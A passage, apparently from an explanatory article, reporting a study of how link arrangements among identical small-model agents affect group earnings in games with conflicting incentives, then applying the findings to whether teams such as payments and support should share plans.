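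The arrangement of the links also mattered, mainly in the games with conflicting incentives. With the number of links fixed at 40, two clusters joined by a bridge earned the least in all three of those games, 13 to 33 percent less than the best arrangement. Networks with a few highly connected agents, or hubs, tended to earn the most, although that result was less clear. Breaking up a hub might therefore make a group with conflicting incentives worse off. If the group is split into two isolated clusters, adding links between them might help more than adding links within them.

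The links showed only past moves, so no agent could summarise or omit anything, and every agent ran on the same small model. The results are a reason to be cautious about publishing every team's plans to every other team, but they give little reason not to tell support what Priya wrote, because payments and support both want the refunds to work.
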